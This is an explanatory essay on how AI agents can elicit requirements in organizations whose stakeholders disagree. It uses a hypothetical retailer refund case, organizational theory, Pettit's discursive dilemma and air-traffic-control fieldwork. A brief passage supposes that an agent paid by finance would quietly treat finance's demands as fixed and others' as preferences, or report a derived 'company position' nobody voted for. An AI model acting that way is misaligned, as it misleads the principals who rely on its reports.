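# How AI agents can find out what an organization wants when its stakeholders disagree

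## What does it take to find out what an organization wants?

Requirements engineering is the branch of software engineering that works out what a system should do for the people it affects. Its practitioners interview those people, watch them work, read their records, show them early versions, and write down what the system must achieve in a form that others can check and build from. Pamela Zave defined the field as concerned with the real-world goals, functions and constraints of software, and with how these relate to precise specifications and change over time. In *Requirements Engineering*, an overview of the field from 2000, Nuseibeh and Easterbrook like this definition because it covers why a system should exist as well as what it should do. They also count the field as part of systems engineering, since software never works apart from the people and equipment around it.

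Mistakes at this stage are expensive. In *Requirements Engineering in the Year 00*, van Lamsweerde reports a survey of more than 8,000 projects at 350 US companies. A third of the projects never finished, and half succeeded only in part, with missing functions, large cost overruns and long delays. When asked for the causes, executives named poor requirements about half the time, including too little user involvement (13%), incomplete requirements (12%) and changing requirements (11%). These are managers' opinions about their own failed projects, so they are weak evidence of what went wrong.

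Finding out what an organization wants has become more pressing now that code takes less effort to produce. Breaux and Singhal (2026), in *The Impact of GenAI on the Future of Requirements Engineering*, describe effort shifting from writing correct code to expressing and checking requirements. *The Specification Paradox* (2026) points to a safeguard that may be lost in this shift. An experienced developer who finds two contradictory requirements may stop and ask about them, whereas an AI system may build something plausible from the flawed text.

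Practitioners prefer to call the early part of this work "eliciting" requirements rather than "gathering" them. Nuseibeh and Easterbrook explain that words like "capture" suggest that anyone can collect requirements by asking the right questions. That usually isn't enough, because people find their needs hard to put into words, experts have tacit knowledge that they can't report by introspection, and people often ask for one particular solution to a problem they haven't mentioned. *Towards Conversational Development Environments* (Gallaba, Arabat and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who asks for a website that displays the latest technology news every day. If the user only wants to keep up with technology, a daily email digest would do.

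Elicitation also includes deciding whom to ask. *Software Engineering for LLM-Based Agents* (2026) defines elicitation as identifying the stakeholders, investigating their work and needs, and clarifying the problem and the boundaries of the proposed system. Identifying the stakeholders takes no time when there is a single customer, but it can be a large part of the job in a company.

### Goals, requirements and assumptions

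A stakeholder is anyone who affects a system or is affected by it, whether or not they are allowed to give it instructions. Stakeholders include customers who pay for the system, developers who maintain it, staff who use it and people whose applications it rejects.

A goal is a state of affairs that stakeholders want, such as "customers trust our refunds." Reaching it may take several people and systems working together, and a program can rarely do it alone.

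"Requirement" is a more ambiguous word. Glinz (2023), in *Requirements Engineering I*, a university course, gives it three meanings: a need that a stakeholder perceives, a property that a system shall have, and the document that records either one. Jackson (1997), in *The meaning of requirements*, argues for a narrower definition, in which a requirement is a condition that the system must bring about or keep true in the world outside the computer. For example, the customer for a lift controller wants the lift to come when somebody presses the button, and can say so without mentioning software. Zave, who developed these ideas with Jackson, goes further and says that for requirements, the environment "is not the most important thing--it is the only thing".

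A program can't act directly on most of that world. The lift controller can do little more than switch a motor on and read the sensors at each floor. A specification therefore states what the program must do with the inputs it can read and the outputs it controls. To show that a program meeting the specification will satisfy the requirement, an engineer has to rely on facts about the world, for example that the car starts to rise when the motor runs with its polarity set upward. Such a fact is called a domain assumption, and the system relies on it but does not enforce it.

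Some wishes can't be met by any specification. Jackson imagines a customer who wants the lift to cancel a request if the passenger who made it gets out early. The wish is clear, but an ordinary lift can't detect which passenger pressed which button, so no program can grant it unless somebody changes the lift. Similarly, an AI agent, meaning a system built on a language model that takes actions with tools, can't fulfil a wish that depends on information its tools don't provide unless somebody changes the tools.

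### How a correct program fails

Zave and Jackson tied these ideas together in 1997 in a short formula:

K, S ⊢ R

K stands for domain knowledge, including domain assumptions; S for the specification; and R for the requirement. The symbol ⊢ means that R follows logically from K and S alone. (Jackson's own paper uses E, for "environment", instead of K.) Engineers can use the formula to test whether they have finished. If they can't derive R from what they have written down, either the specification is too weak or they are relying on an unstated assumption. Godfrey, Berry and Trefler (2023), in *A reference model for requirements engineering*, teach it to students as the Zave–Jackson Validation Formula.

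Even a flawless derivation can give the wrong result, because K can be false. The standard example is the landing of a Lufthansa Airbus A320 at Warsaw on September 14, 1993. Reverse thrust slows an aircraft after touchdown but is catastrophic in the air, so the designers locked it until the aircraft was down. *Report on the Accident to Airbus A320-211 Aircraft in Warsaw* (Main Commission Aircraft Accident Investigation Warsaw, 1994) records the rule they used, which is S below. R and K are a reconstruction of the reasoning behind it.

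- **R:** The reversers deploy on command when the aircraft is on the runway, and never in the air.
- **S:** The reversers deploy on command exactly when the shock absorbers of both main landing gears are compressed.
- **K:** Both shock absorbers are compressed exactly when the aircraft is on the runway.

R follows from K and S. But the crew had heard warnings of wind shear, so they came in fast, and they banked the aircraft against the crosswind. The right main gear touched down 770 meters along the 2,800-meter runway, and the left gear followed nine seconds later, at 1,525 meters. Before the left gear touched down, the crew set the levers to full reverse, but nothing happened because one shock absorber was still extended, and they could not override the lock. The remaining runway was too short to stop on with a wet surface and a strong tailwind. The aircraft ran off the end, hit an embankment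 and caught fire, and two of the 70 people on board died.

The software had satisfied S exactly. O'Reilly's *11.2 Reliability requirements*, an extract from a software engineering textbook, notes that the control system contained no errors. Testing the program against its specification would have found no errors, because the mistake was in K.

Accounts differ on which assumption failed. Van Lamsweerde, in *From Worlds to Machines*, suggests it was the belief that the wheels turn if and only if the plane is moving on the runway, which is untrue when tires slide on a film of water. That fits the wheel brakes, which depended on wheel speed and came on about four seconds after the other systems, but not the reversers, which depended on the shock absorbers alone. The official commission mainly blamed the crew's decisions, noting that they could still have broken off the landing. It listed the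 design of the braking systems as something that also affected the crew's actions.

Van Lamsweerde separates assumptions that hold by natural law from what he calls expectations, which are assumptions about how people and devices outside the program will behave. One example is that a driver who wants to start will press the accelerator. In an office or a warehouse, much of K consists of expectations, such as "staff scan each parcel on the day it arrives". The person who knows that one of them is false may well be someone nobody thought to interview.

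### Many people to serve

So far R has been a single thing that somebody wants. But an organization has several principals, the people or bodies an AI agent acts for and whose instructions it should weigh. *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gives each principal an authority level, some private information and a separate measure of a good outcome. It then combines the measures in a weighted sum, subject to rules of precedence and access.

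People in an organization have unequal authority. In one of the study's scenarios, a chief executive tells the agent to halt development of a new model, while an engineer asks it to continue and post updates to a personal blog. Rank easily settles this conflict, and the study gives every simulated person a rank from 1 to 10. Real authority is less uniform, because it is the recognized right to decide a particular matter. A legal department might decide what the firm must put on record but have no say in how quickly the warehouse unpacks boxes, and a senior manager from another department might have no say in either.

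Stakeholders also have access to different information. In another scenario, the agent guards a salary database. A human resources director may ask it for total spending on salaries, but it must not reveal anything confidential to an engineer who asks about possible pay cuts. Such an agent may see more than any one stakeholder does, so it has to keep track of what it may use, what it may reveal and to whom.

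Other people give the agent no instructions but still have to live with the result. Nuseibeh and Easterbrook point out that a new system changes the work people do and may change who talks to whom in the organization, which is why collecting requirements can turn political. Staff who expect to lose from a change have reasons to be careful about what they tell the person or program asking.

Developers have mostly not trained chat models for this setting. Instruction tuning, the stage at which a model learns from sample requests and answers, normally assigns every instruction to one user role. Yang and colleagues observe that some formats add further roles, such as one for the developer, but still don't distinguish one user from another. A later stage typically reduces people's preferences to a single number, the reward, which the model learns to increase. When several people write to such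 a model, the software that connects them has to put all their messages under the one user role, with names attached as ordinary text. Every interface in the study did this.

Collections of real chats also have one person on the human side of each conversation. WildChat, for example, which *Flipping the Dialogue* (2025) uses to train models that imitate users, holds 478,498 English conversations between ChatGPT and people in 192 countries. A model may still be able to tell two people apart by the names in the text, but it gets little practice at this. Yang and colleagues found frequent failures when users' instructions clashed.

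### The refund case

In a hypothetical case, a retailer asks an AI agent to redesign its refund process. The support department wants the company to pay every refund within a day. Finance wants a fraud check, which can take three days, before the company pays any refund above $200. Legal wants a recorded reason for each refusal. Warehouse staff, who receive the returned goods, follow a practice that no document mentions.

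Support, finance and legal are principals here. The warehouse staff and customers are stakeholders, but they have given the agent no instructions. The request doesn't specify who may settle a disagreement.

Even the simplest of these wishes must be made more precise before anyone could build from it. "Within a day" might be counted from when the customer asks, when the parcel arrives or when somebody accepts the goods. "Pay" might mean sending an order to the bank or having the money reach the customer. Jackson warns that "payment" means different things to different speakers, and to the same speaker at different times. Legal's wish is also ambiguous, since a customer on the third day of a fraud check may already feel refused.

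Support and finance conflict over only some refunds. A $40 refund can go out the same day without objection, but a $250 refund whose fraud check takes three days can't satisfy both departments. Van Lamsweerde distinguishes statements of what people want, which they can negotiate or weaken, from descriptions of how things are, which they can't. Support could accept a longer deadline for large refunds, and finance could raise its threshold. They can't negotiate how long the checks currently take, though the retailer could hire more people to do them.

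The warehouse practice is an unstated need, and the agent could read every policy the retailer has and interview all three departments without learning of it. Suppose that staff set some parcels aside and enter them in the system only at the end of the week. If the agent pays each refund as soon as the system lists the goods as accepted, it meets its specification. The logs show every payment as prompt, but customers still wait for days because K was false, as it was at Warsaw.

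Goals also change, and the redesign may change them. Jackson notes that domain assumptions have to describe the world as it will be once the system is running, and that human habits are hard to predict. If refunds of up to $200 go out within a day and without review, some people will probably learn to claim $199. The redesign would then have made the agent's threshold obsolete, because Finance would want a lower one.

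## Does an organization want anything apart from what its members want?

Support, finance and legal each want something definite from the refund process. It is less clear whether the retailer itself wants anything. If it does, the agent could treat the departments as sources of information about a goal that is independent of their disagreement. If it doesn't, any "company view" the agent reports is its own combination of particular people's views.

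### Official and operative goals

The goals in an organization's mission statement are what the sociologist Charles Perrow called official goals. *The Analysis of Goals in Complex Organizations* (1961) distinguishes them from operative goals, which show in the policies that the organization actually follows. Kerr (1995), in *On the folly of rewarding A, while hoping for B*, quotes Perrow's description of official goals as "purposely vague and general". They don't specify which of several goals comes first or how to pursue them. Kerr adds that official goals are widely accepted because they offend nobody. Operative goals are less widely accepted because they specify where the money will come from and which other goals will lose out.

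The retailer's support, finance and legal teams could all endorse "we treat every customer fairly", but they would disagree about whether to hold refunds above $200 for three days and put up with the complaints. An agent that works from the retailer's published values will find agreement only because no team has had to give anything up yet.

An agent might learn more from what the retailer does, but conduct can mislead too. Kerr describes an insurance company that wanted its staff to pay surgical claims accurately, and measured accuracy by counting returned checks and letters of complaint. Customers complained when the company underpaid them and mostly kept quiet when it overpaid. Doctors' statements often left it unclear which of two procedures, with different benefits, a patient had undergone. Writing to ask would have lowered the share of claims paid within two days, which the company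 also measured. New staff in several sections soon learned the informal rule "When in doubt, pay it out!"

An agent that inferred this insurer's goals from its payment records would conclude that it wanted to be generous, although its managers had never chosen to be. Kerr blames the way the company rewarded its workers. An outstanding worker got a 5% raise, an above-average one got 4%, and a grossly negligent one still got 3%, so workers had little reason to be accurate. But a worker who was absent or late three times in six months lost the entire raise, so the company got good attendance. Kerr allows that in some organizations the people who set the rewards are getting what they want, whatever they claim in public. An agent can't distinguish that case from an honest mistake using payment records alone.

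Perrow expected operative goals to follow power. In his scheme, an organization's technology and stage of growth determine which task matters most at a given time: raising capital, winning legitimacy, finding skilled people or coordinating their work. That task shapes who holds power, which limits the goals the organization can pursue. Perrow later studied a hospital where control passed from the trustees to the doctors and then to the administrators. The official goals changed only gradually, but over the same period the hospital moved from serving poor Jewish patients toward middle-class Jews and gentiles, and research became more important relative to teaching.

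Even a full record of an organization's conduct can fit several goals. The National Foundation for Infantile Paralysis, an American charity set up to fight polio, later took on other diseases. Its goal may have changed, or it may always have been medical research, with polio as the first project, or it may have been to keep the executives in their jobs. An agent reading the retailer's logs would have the same problem. If staff hold large refunds for three days, the goal might be to stop fraud, to keep cash in the bank for longer or to satisfy an auditor, and each goal would call for a different redesign.

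### The firm as a coalition

Richard Cyert and James March thought it was a mistake to look for an organization's own goals. Gibbons (2019), in *March-ing Towards Organizational Economics*, quotes the central claim of their 1963 book, *A Behavioral Theory of the Firm*: "People (i.e., individuals) have goals; collectivities of people do not." They saw a firm as a political coalition whose members stay because they get enough of what they want. Gibbons, an economist who studied under March, credits the two with founding the political view of organizations.

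Coalition members have to offer each other something, and inside a firm they often offer policy commitments. Gibbons gives the example of a business school dean who wins a working majority of the faculty by promising to favor some fields over others, such as strategy over finance. The promise then becomes one of the school's goals. Cyert and March called such side payments "the central process of goal specification". The retailer's $200 threshold might have a similar origin. Perhaps support accepted it two years ago because finance agreed to pay for more call-center staff. If so, an agent that removed the threshold because it seemed inefficient would be breaking a deal, even though no document describes the threshold as part of one.

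Cyert and March also held that firms never fully settle their conflicts. *Content and process* (2023), a review of research in this tradition, describes how firms operate despite this. They can divide the labor so that each department deals with only a few goals. At Motorola, the corporate office saw a new technology as an opportunity while one of the older units saw it as a threat, and the company eventually separated the competing units. Firms can also use slack, meaning resources beyond what routine operations need. A retailer with plenty of cash can absorb some fraud and pay refunds quickly, and the argument between support and finance may only start when cash runs short.

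Managers also attend to goals one at a time. After a month of angry customers they push for faster refunds, and once complaints fall to a tolerable level they look at the fraud figures. They don't weigh speed against fraud at either point. An agent that asks a manager "how much more fraud would you accept to pay refunds a day sooner?" may therefore be asking about a trade-off that nobody at the company has ever made, and the manager could invent an answer on the spot.

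The evidence for this pattern is mixed. According to *Content and process*, several studies found that managers respond to poor results on a lower-priority goal only when a higher-priority one is going well. But Gaba and Greve found that airlines with low profits responded more strongly to safety problems, apparently because an accident could put a struggling airline out of business. The review also notes that much of this research assumes a stable order of priorities that nobody contests. That assumption doesn't hold for support and finance, who disagree about the order.

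If Cyert and March are right, departments with separate targets can pursue contradictory goals for years without resolving them. Redesigning the whole process at once therefore has an easily overlooked drawback, because a single automated process needs one rule for a $250 refund, and writing that rule requires a decision that everyone could previously avoid.

Asking the chief executive wouldn't solve the problem. March described the executive as a political broker who can't end the conflict by paying everyone off and getting them to agree on a higher goal. Gibbons links this to the earlier management writer Chester Barnard's remark that good executives don't issue orders that people cannot or will not obey. The chief executive's account of what the company wants is therefore partly an estimate of what the departments will tolerate.

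The departments' accounts need similar care. Cyert and March expected people to slant information when it bears on a decision they care about, and expected colleagues to correct for it. Finance might quote fraud losses from its worst quarter. The head of support, after years of such meetings, would mentally cut the figure by a third, but an agent that has just arrived wouldn't know to do that.

### Three managers vote on a fraud check

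The coalition view has trouble explaining commitments. A firm signs contracts, adopts policies and gives reasons for its decisions, and its managers may later find that together these commit the firm to something most of them reject. Philosophers who think a group can have its own attitudes start from cases like this.

Suppose three of the retailer's managers must decide whether to introduce the fraud check. They all agree that they should introduce it if and only if fraud losses are serious and a check would cut them.

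| | Fraud losses are serious | A check would cut them | Introduce the check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manager A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Manager B | Yes | No | No |
| Manager C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes (2–1) | Yes (2–1) | No (2–1) |

The majority's answers are inconsistent even though each manager's are consistent. By two votes to one, the group holds that losses are serious, that a check would cut them and that the company should not introduce the check. This happens because A and B accept the first premise, A and C accept the second, and only A accepts both.

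Pettit (2003), in *Groups with Minds of Their Own*, calls this the discursive dilemma. It generalizes a puzzle that the legal scholars Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager found in courts with several judges. If the managers vote directly on the check, they reject it. If the chair takes a vote on each premise and derives the decision from the results, they adopt it. They could also keep the vote against the check and reverse the group's vote on one of the premises. The group would then hold, for example, that a check wouldn't cut losses, although two of its three members think it would.

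A group can even commit itself to something that every member opposes. In Pettit's own example, the employees who own a company consider giving up a pay raise to fund safety equipment. They agree to do so if the danger is serious, the equipment would work and the loss of pay is bearable. Each of three employees accepts two of these premises and rejects a different one, so all three oppose the sacrifice. But each premise passes by two votes to one, so if the group votes on the premises, it is committed to giving up the raise.

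The votes can be months apart. The retailer's managers might agree in March that fraud losses are serious, agree in June that checks work, and vote on the proposal itself in September. An agent that reads the minutes in August could derive "introduce the check" from the two recorded decisions and report it as the company's position, a month before the managers vote it down. The same could happen if the agent uses a questionnaire to ask the managers about losses and effectiveness, then draws the conclusion for them. It would be deciding the proposal by the managers' answers on the premises, even though nobody chose that procedure.

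Pettit argues that groups with a purpose have to deal with such inconsistencies, and that many do so by keeping the group's commitments consistent even when this overrides what most members think. A group that does this forms judgments and intentions that can differ from those of its members, so he counts it as an agent in its own right. His claim is about how such groups decide, and he doesn't believe in a collective consciousness. He and Christian List support the claim with an impossibility theorem related to Arrow's theorem on voting.

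*What Precedent Reveals About Group Agency* tests the idea on the US Supreme Court, where legal scholars have identified scores of these dilemmas. A majority of the justices may share a broad rationale for a decision while only a minority supports each premise behind it. If the Court had a mind of its own, later judges should give those premises as much weight as the rationale, but if its view is only a tally of the justices' views, they should give the rationale more weight. The paper finds no gap between the Court's attitudes and those of its members. Earlier scholars had reported that such decisions make confusing precedents, even though it is clear which side won.

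The philosopher Kirk Ludwig's account fits this result. He holds that a group's decision requires only that each member intends to go along with whatever the majority favors. There may be no group reasons behind it. But a court that decides cases by voting on the outcome is unlikely to be the kind of group that Pettit describes. A committee whose chair takes votes on the premises might be a better example.

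An AI agent doesn't need to settle whether an organization wants anything apart from what its members want, because either way the managers' opinions don't determine the group's answer until somebody picks a procedure for combining them. That gives power to whoever sets the agenda. A finance director who wants the check should ask for separate votes on the premises, while a head of support who opposes it should ask for a single vote on the check.

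### Conflict as inconsistency and as politics

In *Using Mediation Theory to Build a Requirements Conflict Resolution Model*, Ma, Hall and colleagues criticize the field of requirements engineering for treating conflict as a technical issue of inconsistent statements in a specification. Many of the field's methods model the statements, search for contradictions and help people remove them.

This view can narrow the disagreement between support and finance to large refunds, and it can expose disputes that come only from wording, such as what counts as "paid". But it does little to explain why people resist a system whose specification is consistent.

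Ma and colleagues recount a case that Robertson and others published in 1996. A manufacturer decided to invest heavily in new production-planning software, and specialists from the manufacturing and production departments led the decision. People in purchasing and marketing saw the company's problems differently and didn't believe the software would solve them. The system failed. Ma and colleagues blame poor handling of the conflict between the two groups, which is plausible, although a single secondhand case can't rule out other causes. The departments disagreed about which problem to solve, and such a disagreement may never appear as a contradiction between two requirements.

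M. Lynne Markus gave the best-known account of such resistance in *Power, Politics, and MIS Implementation* (1983). Accountants in the divisions of a large company had kept their own records and sent summaries to headquarters. A new financial system put the transactions into a single database controlled by the corporate accountants, who could now look into a division's figures without asking. The corporate accountants liked the system, but the divisional accountants resisted it, and one division kept its old books alongside it despite the extra work. Markus concluded that the shift of power between the two groups explained the resistance better than stubborn users or technical flaws did. If she is right, training and a friendlier interface would have done little good, because the divisional accountants understood what the system did.

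Bergman, King and Lyytinen extended the political argument in 2002 to cover requirements as well as resistance. In a large project, they argued, groups with different interests and resources contend over which problem the system should solve, and the requirements record the settlement they reach. This would explain why a department may defend a requirement it no longer needs, or why a sentence in a specification is so vague, since the vagueness may have allowed both sides to sign. Milne and Maiden argued along similar lines in 2012 that requirements engineers should study power and politics openly.

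The political view is easy to overuse. An agent that treats every objection as a bid for control may not check whether the objection is true. Finance may be protecting its influence and also be right that fraud costs the retailer a lot of money. Whatever the agent suspects about finance's motives, it can check the claim about fraud against the loss figures. It needs the technical view to work out which demands can't be met together, and the political view to understand why people won't give them up.

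### Who gets counted

An agent that reports "what the retailer wants" has already taken sides to some extent, because the mission statement favors whoever drafted it, the logs favor the practices that past incentives produced, and the result of a vote depends on the question. The agent is also unlikely to be neutral itself. Ma and colleagues observe that the requirements engineers who mediate between stakeholders are rarely neutral, because either the client or the supplier employs them. If finance pays for the agent and writes its standing instructions, the agent will probably treat the fraud check as a fixed requirement and the one-day deadline as a preference. The agent would be more honest if it reported that finance requires the check, that support objects, and that nobody with authority over both has decided.

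LaCroix (2026) argues in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* that it makes no sense to ask whether an AI system is aligned (acts in accordance with human values) without asking for whom. A system can fail people because its objective is wrong or because they can't see what it is doing. It can also have a well-specified objective, work transparently and still serve one group at the expense of another. LaCroix uses "principal" to include anyone the system affects, so this last failure covers people who have no right to give it instructions. In predictive policing, for example, software trained on biased arrest records helps direct the police, and the communities it affects most are the least able to correct it.

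In the refund case, the broad definition of a stakeholder covers the warehouse staff and the customers, who have no authority. But it also covers delivery drivers, card companies and the customers' families, and it gives the agent no rule for where to stop. Ma, Hall and Barker, in *Building a narrative based Requirements Engineering mediation model*, recommend identifying stakeholders' roles before hearing their accounts of a conflict. They also have the engineer write a persona (a fictional person who stands for a role) and an "extreme character". A persona of a customer who lives from one paycheck to the next might remind the three departments what a three-day wait for a $250 refund means. But a persona can't correct its author's mistakes, so it is a poor substitute for asking a few such customers.

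The departments can speak for some of these people, but not equally well. Support will tell the agent what customers want, but it learns this largely from the customers who complain. The insurer in Kerr's article likewise heard from the people it had underpaid and seldom from the rest. A customer who waits three days for a refund, says nothing and stops shopping there won't appear in support's complaints, finance's fraud figures or legal's record of refusals. The agent would have to look for that customer in the sales data, which none of its principals has asked it to do.

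## Why is it not enough to ask people what they need?

A customer who quietly stops shopping at the retailer might well explain why if asked, but people can also answer willingly and in good faith and still mislead whoever asked. *Techniques for Requirements Elicitation* (Goguen and Linde, 1993) reviews the usual ways of asking: questionnaires, interviews, group workshops, and sessions in which people think aloud as they work. It concludes that none of these can elicit tacit knowledge, which is what people know how to do but do not, or cannot, put into words.

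Researchers in linguistics and education sometimes ask people how they tie their shoelaces, and people who do it every morning explain it very badly. Goguen and Linde, who use this example, aren't surprised, because people learn to tie a bow by watching someone else and never have to describe it. A sailor might do better, because sailors have words for knots and their parts. The general difficulty, which social scientists call the say-do problem, is that people's accounts of how they weave a basket, choose a chief or write a program have no simple relation to what an observer sees them do.

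### What a better question can fix

Some bad answers result from the question itself. Goguen and Linde reproduce a survey interview in which the interviewer asks whether the respondent is a Republican, a Democrat, an independent "or what". The respondent answers "As a person", then "a Christian", and then explains that Jehovah's Witnesses look to God's kingdom for their government. In an ordinary conversation, this could have led to an interesting discussion. But survey interviewers must read each question as written and may not discuss what it means, so the interviewer probably recorded the answer as "Other" or "Don't know".

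The retailer's agent could make the same mistake in the warehouse. If it asks "How often do you enter returns late?", staff who enter the set-aside parcels every Friday may truthfully answer "never", because they consider Friday on time. The agent would do better to ask what happens to a parcel between the loading door and the computer, and to follow up on whatever staff mention.

Follow-up questions help only if somebody notices that the two sides mean different things. Goguen and Linde mention an airline operations room where workers wanted a space to work together and agreed to a plan to extend a long tabletop. Once they had the extension, its angle made it harder for them to look at documents together than before. They would probably have learned more from a cardboard mock-up than from another interview.

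In workshops where people differ widely in rank, some may be afraid to say what they think, especially if it is unpopular. Rewording the question does little for them, but changing who is listening might help. Goguen and Linde illustrate the effect of the setting with research on Black American children. Early experimenters put a child in a room with an adult, usually white, who showed the child a toy and asked for a full description. The children spoke little and hesitantly, and the researchers concluded that they lacked language. The linguist William Labov instead took a rabbit into a classroom, told the children it was shy and needed somebody to talk to it, and went out with the teacher, leaving a tape recorder running. The children talked fluently and at length.

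Goguen and Linde think the quiet children had judged their situation well. A powerful stranger was asking about an object in plain view, and saying little was the safest thing to do. A warehouse worker might also feel safest saying little to an agent that finance pays for. A private conversation, with a promise about who will see the notes, could encourage the worker to speak more than careful wording would.

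Even a skillful interview, whether by a person or a language model, is not enough to uncover tacit knowledge. Asking people to think aloud might not solve this either, since Goguen and Linde doubt that it gives a direct record of their thoughts. They quote a student solving a logic problem aloud who says "excuse me, excuse me" after a wrong turn. People don't apologize to themselves like that, so the student was probably performing for a listener. Goguen and Linde also argue that the method must be unsound because its supporters used it to defend the General Problem Solver, an early AI program that turned out to be a poor model of human thinking. That argument is weaker, since the transcripts could have been accurate even though the model was wrong.

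Sutcliffe and Sawyer (2013) are more hopeful about interviews. Their survey of the field's techniques, *Requirements Elicitation*, separates "known unknowns", the gaps an analyst can plan questions about, from "unknown knowns", the things somebody in the organization knows but the analyst doesn't know to ask about. They think open-ended questions can bring out some unknown knowns, but that workshops rarely do.

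The disagreement is partly about whether people can put what they know into words. Warehouse staff could easily describe the Friday routine if a question happened to bring it up. They might find it much harder to explain how they choose which parcels to set aside, if experienced workers judge by the weight of a box or the look of the tape.

### Watching the work

The usual remedy is ethnography, in which a researcher spends weeks or months with a group, watches its members at work and tries to understand the work as they do. In a project that began around 1990, sociologists and software engineers at Lancaster University used it to design a display for air traffic controllers. Sommerville, Bentley and colleagues (1994), in *Cooperative Systems Design*, knew of no earlier project that had combined such fieldwork with building software, so they worked out their own procedure:

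1. The ethnographer and the developers spend time in the control center and read its manuals, to get a general understanding of the work.
2. The developers start on a general system for displaying flight information. Meanwhile the ethnographer keeps watching and reports back regularly. This took about three months.
3. In debriefing meetings, the developers question the ethnographer about what the controllers were doing and why. They often pick out practices that would be hard to automate.
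4. The ethnographer goes back to the control room with the developers' questions, and the next debriefing produces new ones. The developers turn the answers into a prototype.
5. The ethnographer tries the prototype first, standing in for a controller, and then real controllers try it.

The ethnographer brings no list of questions to the first visits and tries not to judge what people do. The field notes have no fixed structure and only their writer can interpret them, so the designers learn mostly by talking with the ethnographer. Hughes, O'Brien and colleagues (1994), in *Presenting ethnography in the requirements process*, report that the first round of fieldwork took about four weeks and all of the fieldwork about eighteen months, in a three-year project.

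When the engineers asked which requirements were critical, the sociologists objected that asking this meant splitting a coherent whole, the work, into isolated activities. The engineers agreed, but pointed out that nobody can build software without deciding what to leave out. The sociologists eventually accepted that they would have to help decide.

### What the paper strips did

UK air traffic controllers who handle aircraft between airports work in teams of five, with one team for each sector of airspace. Their radar shows where aircraft are now. To plan ahead, they use paper flight strips, one for each aircraft, which list its route, height and expected times. A printer produces each strip 40 minutes before the aircraft enters the sector. Controllers slot the strips into a rack, reorder them as the traffic changes and write each instruction to an aircraft on that aircraft's strip.

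The fieldwork suggested that controllers should keep sorting the rack by hand, although a designer following a common guideline would give this repetitive task to a computer and leave people to do what they are best at. Controllers paid attention to an aircraft and related ones as they placed its strip, which kept up their mental picture of the airspace. If a computer placed the strips, controllers would have to search the display for changes and could miss one. Assistants fitted the strips into holders, whose colors separated flights on different headings. They read each strip as they did so and caught errors, such as a familiar flight number listed with the wrong airport.

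Some controllers had said that "working the strips" was the essence of the job, so an interview could have revealed that the strips mattered. The fieldwork also explained what handling them achieved, and the designers could use that explanation. In their prototype, controllers still had to move each new strip into position, although the computer made room for it. The computer chose the color and checked the flight details against the database, but the assistant still handed the strip to the controller so that a person had another chance to spot a mistake. The designers also refused to let controllers customize the display, because supervisors walk around the room and need to read any rack at a glance.

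In *Is Paper Safer?*, Mackay came to similar conclusions in France. She followed one team at a control center near Paris for four months, including nights and weekends. For the first six weeks she only watched. She then filmed almost 50 hours of work and showed edited clips to the controllers to check her interpretations. She also compared eight control rooms in France and the Netherlands. Most controllers who took over a position touched every strip and rearranged some. During handovers, whoever picked up a strip became responsible for that aircraft, and everyone in the room could see this happen. The engineers she spoke to thought the strips mattered because of the information printed on them, and one engineering manager called them "old-fashioned".

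Mackay saw that controllers without a position often followed the traffic while they stood chatting near their colleagues. A controller would break off in the middle of a sentence to deal with a problem at a nearby desk, and come back as much as half an hour later to finish the sentence. A casual visitor would have missed this, and a visiting American pilot remarked on how relaxed the controllers' life was.

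Two separate studies in different countries thus found that the strips do more than hold information. The evidence that removing them would be dangerous is weaker, because neither study measured whether controllers make more mistakes without paper. Sommerville and colleagues only suspect that conventional methods would have missed what they found, since nobody tried those methods alongside. The controllers reacted well to the Lancaster prototype, but they also found major defects that the ethnographer had missed when standing in for them. The ethnographer had learned from long observation how the team worked together, but not the technical side of the job.

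### Is fieldwork worth the time?

Few companies will wait eighteen months, and Sommerville and colleagues concede that ethnography in this form is too slow for products that must reach the market quickly. But the designers didn't need all of that time. Hughes and colleagues noticed that the fieldwork became less useful to the designers as the project went on, although the sociologists could have kept learning from it.

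The group then tried what it called "quick and dirty" fieldwork. The observer makes short, focused visits, accepts that the picture will be incomplete, and looks for the parts of the work that matter most to the design. In a related exercise, a computer company was thinking of buying a model of how building societies (British savings and mortgage lenders) work, and asked the group to check it. A fieldworker spent about three weeks in two branches. The model represented the front desk as a series of tasks and flows of information, but customers kept interrupting the cashiers' paperwork, and the cashiers couldn't predict what any customer would want. The company decided not to buy the model.

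This is encouraging, though the company already had doubts about the model, and it is easier to see what a finished model leaves out than to work out what a new system should do. Quick fieldwork went less well in a study of software developers at two industrial sites. The job was too big for one fieldworker, and the engineers who were supposed to use the findings worked almost independently of the fieldwork. In *Working with "Constant Interruption"*, Rouncefield, Hughes and colleagues (1994) used quick fieldwork in a small office that was considering more computers, so the method isn't limited to control rooms.

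Another objection is that observation can only show how people work now. Goguen and Linde accept that nobody can directly observe people using a system that doesn't exist yet. Sommerville and colleagues reply that designers should find out what a practice achieves and need not copy it, as they did when they automated the colors and kept the handover. The same observations can still lead to different designs. Mackay instead proposed keeping the paper strips and making them the controllers' interface to the computer.

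In the warehouse, the Friday routine might exist because the supervisor who must inspect damaged goods comes in only on Fridays, or it might be a habit left over from an old computer system. An observer who recorded the routine without finding out why it existed couldn't tell the designers whether to keep it.

Designers also complain that fieldwork doesn't give them requirements, and Sommerville and colleagues largely agree. Fieldwork tends to produce constraints, including things the system must not do, and it rarely suggests how to support an activity once a computer is involved. An observer in the warehouse might come back with "don't accept returned goods before somebody has opened the box". That wouldn't be enough to design a refund process, but it would rule out any process that skips this check.

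To save money, Goguen and Linde recommend "zooming", which often starts with general observation to learn which groups exist, what they want and what categories they use. Interviews or questionnaires can then show which problems people find most important. The most expensive work, such as analyzing recordings of people talking, can be reserved for the few places that need it. For the refund process, this could mean a few days in the warehouse, then interviews in every department, then a return visit to watch how staff choose which parcels to set aside.

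### What an AI agent can learn from records

The retailer's agent can't watch people work in the warehouse, but it can read far more than any ethnographer could. Written rules, though, leave out much of what colleagues take for granted. *Addressing Organizational Issues in Requirements Engineering Practice* cites Goguen's observation that people spell out practical information only as far as is useful and leave the rest tacit. Official rules can also describe a way of working that nobody follows. One French air traffic controller told Mackay that following the rules exactly, as a form of strike, could cut traffic by half or more. If that is even partly true, an agent that learned the job from the rule book would misunderstand how controllers keep traffic moving.

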